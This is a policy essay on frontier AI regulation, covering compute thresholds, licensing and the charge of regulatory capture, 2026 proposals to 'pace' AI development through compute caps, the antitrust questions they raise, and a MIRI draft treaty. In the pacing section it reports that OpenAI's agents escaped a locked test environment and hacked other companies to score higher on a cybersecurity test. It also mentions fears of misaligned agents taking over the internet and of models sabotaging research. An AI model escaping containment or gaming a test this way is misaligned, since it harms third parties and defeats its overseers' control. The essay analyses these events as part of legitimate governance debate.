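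The EU offers more certainty on this point. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $25 million in rented chips. Hardly any start-up adapting an existing model would spend that much.

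Differences between state laws add to the uncertainty. A small developer must report the same incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, and may later have to follow a federal rule too. A single national law would help such a company more than it would help Google, which already has lawyers in every state. The Future of Privacy Forum cautions that federal preemption of state laws would create new disputes, because many of those laws cover both how a company develops a model and how it offers the model to the public.

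The argument that compute thresholds keep new firms out is therefore weak for the US state laws as they stand. It is stronger for the EU threshold, which applies regardless of a firm's revenue and costs less to reach every year. Neither set of laws directly changes who holds the chips or caps the number of developers. Stronger claims about protecting incumbents concern licensing, which would require developers to get permission before starting a training run.

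### What training compute fails to measure

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, raises a different objection to thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that training FLOP is a poor predictor of risk. Better data, fine-tuning and training a small model on a large one's outputs all improve performance with little extra compute. One of her examples is her own lab's Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters that outperformed the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She also objects that governments chose their thresholds without evidence that danger begins at those levels. If governments must use thresholds, she recommends that they adjust them as the whole field changes and combine compute with other measures of risk.

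The comparison between Aya and BLOOM supports only part of this case. Because BLOOM was older, its loss to Aya shows that a given amount of compute yields more capability each year, but not that compute makes little difference among models built at the same time with similar methods. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, makes this narrower point in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. It approves of SB 53's limited scope but expects the threshold to miss powerful models as training methods improve, since efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, efficiency rises eightfold in four years, and a model that once required 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 1.25 × 10²⁵.

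A fixed threshold can thus become both too strict and too lenient, covering more ordinary models as compute gets cheaper while missing efficient models with dangerous abilities. Lowering it would address Hooker's objection by catching more of the dangerous models, but it would also bring in smaller firms, and the barrier-to-entry objection is a reason to raise it. California's legislature acknowledged the problem in SB 53, which states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can act on it.

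Reasoning at run time weakens thresholds further. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it generates. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 500-token answer, it uses 200 times as much compute on the question and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, but its training FLOP stays the same. California and New York count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, so a developer with a base run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could cross the threshold by adding 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of such training, but neither state counts the compute that users later use for answers. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 competed with OpenAI's best released reasoning model of the time, although V3, the base model it was built on, was well below every threshold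 for systemic or catastrophic risk.

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter that a regulator can use to find models that deserve a closer look, before relying on tests of what each model can do. Belfield explains that compute has an advantage over tests because a developer knows its planned FLOP before training but often discovers a model's capabilities only afterward. The EU's law fits this defense fairly well, because the Commission can add a model that the filter missed. California's SB 53 fits it less well, because it excludes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP even if tests show that the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

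### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed another trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate a company once it spends enough on AI research and development, regardless of the FLOP used to train any one model. A company knows its budget in advance, and the duties would cover everything it does with AI, including its security and its use of unreleased models. Small firms would stay exempt even if they trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. But a company that reaches the frontier cheaply would also escape, which is the same weakness that DeepSeek exposed.

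The FRONTIER Act would combine a compute threshold with revenue and spending thresholds. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), any developer above 10²⁶ FLOP would publish reports on its models. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a public safety framework and an annual audit. The top tier, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would have to give a licensed outside organization continuous access to its records. The government could raise all of these thresholds by regulation, without a new act of Congress each time compute became cheaper.

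The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a frontier model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. No American law with a compute threshold now grants this power. A final order would last 90 days, each renewal would need a new finding, and the developer could challenge the order in court. Companies would still not need permission to start a training run.

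## Licensing proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In 2023 the head of OpenAI asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. Critics replied that OpenAI wanted protection from competitors. They call this regulatory capture, in which an industry or its leading firms shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public, and they have made similar accusations about most AI safety bills since.

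### The licensing proposals of 2023

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for specific reforms. Altman proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). The agency could also take licenses away. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves onto other computers, and independent auditors would check the results. Altman thought a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide who needed a license, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules.

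Altman was more cautious in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). He asked for "licensing or registration requirements", and a registration requirement would not necessarily let an agency refuse anyone. The law firm Pillsbury noted that senators from both parties, including Lindsey Graham and Cory Booker, liked the idea of an agency. IBM's witness preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

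Two months later, 24 researchers published a more detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). It recommended that governments develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and find ways to enforce the standards, such as licensing. A government could require a license to release a frontier model widely, as it does for a new drug, or even to develop one. To get a development license, a company might have to protect its models against theft and assess the risks before each training run. The researchers thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI and could be excessive for the models of 2023.

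A company with a duty to report can train its model, file the documents and carry on unless someone objects, but a company that needs a license has to wait for the authority's approval. Licensing therefore gives one office the power to decide how many developers there are, even if that office controls no chips.

### The case against licensing

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, by Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organization fast.ai, is the most developed reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*. Howard observes that nobody can build a general-purpose tool, whether a pen or an AI model, that is impossible to misuse. A regulator determined to prevent misuse must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow access only through a controlled service such as ChatGPT. The developer's own staff would still have the full model. If AI becomes as powerful as supporters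 of licensing fear, this difference in access becomes a difference in power that society may be unable to reverse. Howard would rather spread powerful models widely so that more people can study them and defend against their misuse.

This argument doesn't require anyone to be corrupt, since honest officials enforcing a well-meant rule would produce the same result. Howard had made a related point in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (May 2023), written with the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. They argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

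Other critics accused the companies of bad faith. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, said in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied an older theory about Prohibition to AI. In that theory, "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining America, while "bootleggers" stood to get rich selling it illegally (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen sees AI safety advocates as the Baptists and executives who would profit from less competition as the bootleggers. In a June 2023 essay quoted in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he warned against letting big AI companies form a cartel under government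 protection.

In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, described being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (background in Lee (2025), *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

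These critics run together three claims that need different evidence:

- **Incumbents would gain from the rule.** Evidence for this would be costs, delays or refusals that fall harder on new firms than on established ones.
- **Incumbents seek the rule in order to gain.** This calls for evidence about motive, such as internal documents, or a record of lobbying for burdens on smaller rivals and against exemptions for them.
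- **Safety advocates act for the incumbents.** Shared funding and staff would be relevant, but the better test is what advocates do when a company's interests conflict with their stated goals.

A rule can help incumbents even if nobody intended it to. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, acknowledges that capture "need not be a corrupt" process. A company may also seek an advantage and fail to get it.

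### Whether incumbents would gain

The critics have a good argument against licensing. Suppose a start-up has reserved 10,000 H100s at $3 an hour each and the licensing agency takes 90 days to review its application. The idle chips cost $720,000 a day, or about $65 million over the review, almost as much as the $75 million training run for the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier. Google could use its chips to serve customers while it waited for a license. The start-up could avoid this cost by reserving chips only after approval, but it would still lose three months.

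Established companies would also have more influence over the standards. Officials who lack expertise get it from the companies that have it, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that those companies have a stake in the rules. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough scientists. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported safety reviews, called capture a danger because heavy burdens could keep out "the little players".

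Anderljung and his co-authors conceded that regulation can increase the power of incumbents. They proposed subsidizing compliance for smaller developers, using independent experts, and requiring former regulators to wait before working for the companies they oversaw. These measures would reduce compliance costs and conflicts of interest, but the agency could still refuse an application.

An economist at a US think tank, interviewed for a study of capture, gave a different reply, arguing that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Like Belfield's similar argument about compliance costs, this is convincing about paperwork but less so about licensing, because money doesn't help a company if the agency refuses it a license. It also doesn't address Howard's concern, which is mainly about people who will never train a frontier model but could use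 one if its developer published it.

The charge of regulatory capture is much weaker against California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require no license and exempt smaller developers from most duties.

### Whether companies seek rules that shut out rivals

Altman's testimony is the best evidence for this claim. OpenAI had the leading model in 2023, and its chief executive was asking for a license that future competitors would need. When Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman replied that having few companies at the frontier had "benefits and danger", and said one benefit was that regulators would have fewer to watch. But he also told the senators that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI and Google, and that it would be a mistake to impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. A company trying to keep start-ups out would not normally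 argue for exempting them, although it gives up little by doing so if the rule still applies to them once they grow into rivals.

OpenAI's later conduct does not fit the accusation well. California's SB 1047, introduced in 2024, was milder than Altman's proposal. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic first asked for changes, including weaker enforcement before any harm occurred, and then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September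 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

OpenAI said it opposed SB 1047 because frontier safety was a matter for the federal government, so it could have wanted a federal license and disliked a state law that gave it no advantage. By May 2025, however, Altman was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier request for a licensing agency. OpenAI faced far more competition by then, so a license that kept rivals out would have been more useful to it. A simpler explanation for the change is that OpenAI had come to see regulation mainly as a burden.

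Anthropic is a better target for the accusation because it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead and Andreessen Horowitz criticized the bill. The bill's reporting duties resembled what Anthropic already did voluntarily, so the law would require little change from Anthropic and might force competitors to adopt the same practices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected Sacks's charge, and Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, defended the company (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and said that Anthropic had no reason to damage start-ups, which are among its most important customers. Clark had also objected to an early version of the RAISE Act, partly because he thought it might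 burden smaller companies, but its sponsor, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores, replied that it didn't cover them. Anthropic may well have wanted to bind its large competitors, but there is little sign in its record that it tried to keep out small ones.

Most of the money in AI politics has gone toward preventing or weakening regulation. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, compared with $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic, although these totals cover every issue they lobbied on. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections), said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes state AI laws that it considers burdensome, and it first targeted Bores, who was running for Congress. Meta has committed tens of millions more to super PACs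 of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) found the same emphasis in 17 interviews, conducted in early 2024, with experts from government, universities and civil society, none of them known to work for a developer of general-purpose AI. The paper defines capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so a company can capture policy by blocking a law as well as by writing one. Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none. The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews. Most interviewees did not think that US policy was captured yet.

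Agenda-setting was the most common form of influence, coming up in 15 interviews. Companies told officials, for example, that regulation would cost the United States its race with China. They also promoted their own voluntary safety policies as models for regulation. One former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors had to match them. Critics suspect Anthropic of something similar. The sample is small, and one interviewee doubted that companies wanted regulatory barriers on the grounds that they had not yet commercialized their products, which they have since done.

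In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) analyzed 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate, and violations or contentious readings of existing law. Companies most often justified themselves by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and her co-authors are critical of the AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. News coverage is a poor guide to how common each tactic is, because quiet lobbying for a favorable standard gets less coverage than an open fight against a law. Still, two quite different methods both suggest that companies mainly want deregulation.

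Critics of licensing also have financial interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, and LeCun's employer was giving away its models to compete with OpenAI. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture for this reason, citing both Andreessen and LeCun. But financial interests don't disprove the critics' accusations or Altman's warnings about the risks of AI.

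### Whether safety advocates act for the companies

AI safety groups and AI companies do have close ties. *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, eight of whom listed an affiliation with an AI developer: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, and one each with Microsoft and Cohere's research lab. The Cohere researcher, Sara Hooker, published her critique of compute thresholds a year later, so being listed as an author didn't imply agreement with every proposal.

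Funding connects the two groups more closely, especially in Anthropic's case. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Its main donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving's former co-chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president and now works at the company. Jaan Tallinn, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Open Philanthropy also funded a program that placed technology fellows in congressional offices, some of which worked on AI legislation. These ties give critics reason to examine safety groups' proposals, and legislators should know about them.

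Safety groups have nevertheless repeatedly supported measures that leading companies disliked. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause would have stopped OpenAI from extending its lead while others caught up, and Altman rejected it at the May hearing. However, at least one signatory, Musk, had a commercial interest, since he founded a competing company, xAI, that same year.

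SB 1047 was a similar test of the capture charge. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth-led group Encode co-sponsored the bill, while OpenAI opposed it and Anthropic tried to weaken it. Critics pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that might sell safety testing, and Hendrycks gave up his stake. OpenAI evidently did not treat Encode as an ally, since in 2025 it subpoenaed the group for information about its funding and any links to Musk.

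Safety advocates also point out that researchers were writing about the loss of human control over AI more than a decade before OpenAI existed. This is a good answer to the charge that companies invented the risk to sell regulation, but it doesn't refute Andreessen, who assumes that the Baptists are sincere and predicts that the bootleggers will profit anyway. A better answer to him is that the supposed bootleggers have mostly fought the bills that safety groups sponsored. That answer would be much weaker if safety groups and a leading developer campaigned together for a license, because the same companies would then have both a reason to support the rule and a chance to help write its standards.

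## Proposals to slow frontier companies by limiting how they use compute

In the summer of 2026, employees and executives of the leading AI companies began asking the US government to help with "pacing", their term for deliberately slowing the development of more capable models without necessarily stopping it. Most of the domestic proposals that followed would regulate how a company uses its computing power, such as how much goes to building better models and how much to serving customers. The proposals would leave chips with their current owners and would not require developers to get a license.

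### From an open letter to a delayed training run

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and later said the world might have to pace AI development.

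A week later, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked for the means to slow down later, not for a pause. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline. Every company might prefer a general slowdown, but one that slows alone loses ground.

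On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must slow down now. He argued that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan would start with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

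On November 30, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei's announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls for legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of this but objects that Anthropic, by staying at the front, encourages other companies to race (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

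### Minimum shares, older models and risk limits

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, published in November, Leicht (2026) complained of pacing that "no one knows what that means". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, had tried to make the idea concrete in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) described four tentative options for US regulation.

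The simplest proposal is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to run models for outside customers.

A second option would set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. A company might have to use 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. The company would publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, and auditors would not try to separate safety research from capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful), because the two often overlap. The company could still use that compute to improve its models, but its rivals would get the improvements free. Third-party auditors with extensive access to the company would check the shares, and the government would measure models' abilities and adjust the minimums.

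The third option would bar companies from using a model for AI research until some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. A model finished in January could not help build its successor until October. This would slow recursive self-improvement and delay when a model could sabotage research. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is similar but about a twentieth as long. Lifland and his colleagues recommend choosing either this rule or the minimum shares.

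Their last option would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and the government might require that chance to stay below 1% a month. The group considers this the best system if officials run it well, but warns that subjective risk estimates leave room for incompetence or malice. The example limit is also strikingly high, compounding to 11% over a year for one company and about 45% for five companies if their risks are independent. A regulator could reduce that total by allowing fewer companies, so a risk limit gives it a reason to centralize development, unlike minimum compute shares.

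### Verified disclosures and a 15% cap

In November the AI Futures Project proposed that companies publish audited figures on how they use compute, then shift compute away from capabilities research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, call the audited figures "verified compute allocation disclosures".

If a researcher ran an experiment on 1,000 chips for four days, the company would log 96,000 chip-hours, along with the researcher's name, the chip type, the code and the data. It would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI tools and human reviewers would then classify the job, counting it as capabilities work if it made models more capable at all, even if it also improved safety. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish its totals, an estimate of its error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it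 had classified as non-capabilities work. A third-party auditor would verify the report.

Larsen and Dean illustrate the shift with a sample company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic that the company reuses for training also counts as capabilities work, which brings the capabilities totals to 66% and 20%.

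If this company had a million H100-equivalents, the limit would cut the number used for capabilities research from 640,000 to 190,000. Because the limit is a percentage of the company's compute, the number allowed would rise as the company acquired more. If its stock grew 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for the world's compute, 19% of it would reach 640,000 after about 15 months. To keep research slow for longer, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

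Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", the very rapid progress they expect once AI takes over AI research, by a year. The timing matters because the project expects AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027 unless companies slow down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) bases that forecast heavily on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The one-year estimate also assumes that companies obey the cap and that research slows substantially when it has less compute. Larsen and Dean say a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable, such as the project's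 proposed US–China agreement.

Other methods of pacing would restrict training itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) welcome the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but think developers could game the measure.

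In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that delaying training runs has another weakness. Researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, and the company can apply them all at once when training resumes. Anthropic's six-week delay has this weakness unless its research slows too.

### Whether auditors could check the figures

A company could evade a cap by hiding chips, using outside compute or passing off capabilities research as safety work. In the longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method would not withstand such evasion, but argue that more thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, one that reported 15% could be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows.

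Penalties would also have to be larger. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires. The law's maximum fine of $1 million is enough to rent a million H100s for 20 minutes, at $3 an hour each. They therefore want to later move the disclosures to documents where false statements carry real liability, such as financial reports. That would matter to Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November.

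The auditors' independence is another problem. Amodei named METR as a possible provider of embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them. He expects evaluators on much lower salaries to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the industry paid them competitive salaries, he thinks they would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. Amodei's November essay partly answers this by asking Congress to make embedded evaluators mandatory, but a mandate would not determine who pays them.

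### Freezing the ranking or letting followers catch up

Limits on compute use are practical because there are few leading companies to audit. The limits may also protect those companies, depending on who has to obey them.

Capping the share of compute that companies use for capabilities research could widen a leader's advantage over a challenger. If a leader uses 64% of its 2 million H100-equivalents for this research, and a challenger uses 90% of its 400,000 because it has few customers, they have 1.28 million and 360,000 for research, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. A 15% cap would leave them with 300,000 and 60,000, a ratio of 5 to 1. A rule that reserved 70% of compute for outside customers would be even harder on the challenger, which might not find enough customers. But if regulators exempted the challenger from the cap, it would have 360,000 to the leader's 300,000 and could overtake it. Dean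 and Larsen devote an appendix to how rules might cover only frontier companies. An exemption that ended as a challenger approached the frontier would let it catch up but make it hard to pull ahead.

The same problem arises between countries. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a year's delay could use up the lead if Chinese companies kept their pace. Lifland and his colleagues expect Chinese companies to slow too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the more important American advantage is compute, with about nine times as much AI compute as China. That advantage would survive a slowdown as long as export controls held. Amodei likewise wants to keep the controls while pursuing an agreement with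 China.

Pacing could also spread some of AI's benefits. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. In the sample company, the compute that serves customers would grow 2.7-fold. But customers would still use the models on the company's terms, so this does not answer Howard's objection that only the developer's staff have the full model.

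Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race when he made them. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not require companies to sacrifice "commercial advantage". A leading company gives up much less if everyone has to slow down than if it slows down alone. Anthropic's delay is some evidence against a purely selfish motive, since its competitors did not have to delay too.

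### The collusion suit and the antitrust waiver

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Because of this law, Amodei asked the government in September to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

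On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, making subscriptions less valuable, and they seek triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026), they do not object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

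The plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and public praise for a proposal is weak evidence of one. The weeks of joint work that OpenAI confirmed may be stronger evidence, although companies can work together on safety without agreeing on how fast to develop their models.

When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists in November, most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. For example, the Justice Department could issue a business review letter stating whether it would challenge a particular plan. One respondent in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an engineers' society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The court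 refused to accept safety as a defense for suppressing competition, which is a bad precedent for companies that agree to slow down.

Critics of concentrated corporate power are harsher. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests.

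Companies would not need an antitrust waiver to obey a compute cap imposed by Congress, because complying with a law is not an agreement between competitors. A company could also publish its own compute figures without consulting its rivals. Regular disclosures from every leading company carry more risk, because they would let competitors check whether the others were holding back, as cartel members do to catch cheats. Neither a waiver nor a law had enough political support in September. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would grant the companies an exemption, and President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

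## MIRI's draft treaty to cap training and gather chips into monitored sites

Rules that slow American companies don't bind developers elsewhere. Some AI safety advocates therefore want a treaty with a global compute cap, an amount of training FLOP that nobody may exceed.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft treaty, written while Miotti worked at the AI company Conjecture. Governments would ban the development, possession and use of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have outlawed GPT-4, a model already on sale. Developers of systems trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Signatories would report their large stocks of AI hardware and negotiate in good faith to create an agency that could enforce the treaty. A commenter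 on the forum page *International treaty for global compute caps* noticed that the text has no exemption for an international laboratory, though a related policy paper had suggested one. The commenter thought an exemption would be a very bad idea because nobody knows how to build human-level AI safely, whoever is in charge.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, published a far more detailed draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. They concede that the political will for this does not exist and describe many of their numbers as guesses.

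### What anyone could still train

The agreement sets three limits on training. The costs below assume, as before, that H100s rent for $3 an hour and run at 40% of peak speed.

| Training run | Approximate chip rental | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Up to $21,000 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | $21,000 to $2.1 million | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Over $2.1 million | Ban |
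| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Over $210,000 | Ban |

DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much training compute as the draft treaty's cap allows. Under the cap, a new model trained on 15 trillion tokens could have at most about 11 billion parameters. The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold, so it would stop many developers that current laws barely affect.

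Existing models could stay in use. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and since developers had published the weights of many of them, no government could recall every copy. A separate limit on further training is meant to stop people from improving these models substantially. Nobody could build a new frontier model, so no company could pull ahead. But the companies with the best models when the agreement took effect could keep selling them, and their lead might last as long as the halt.

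A developer in the middle band would first submit all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would then both have to approve the run in writing, and either side could demand changes. The developer could use only techniques on an official whitelist. A new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

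A Brazilian university that wanted to train a language model with 1 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would need the consent of both the US and China. The training would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, or about $25,000 of rented chips. The Technical Body could authorize exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, but either the US or China could veto them.

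### Moving chips into declared sites

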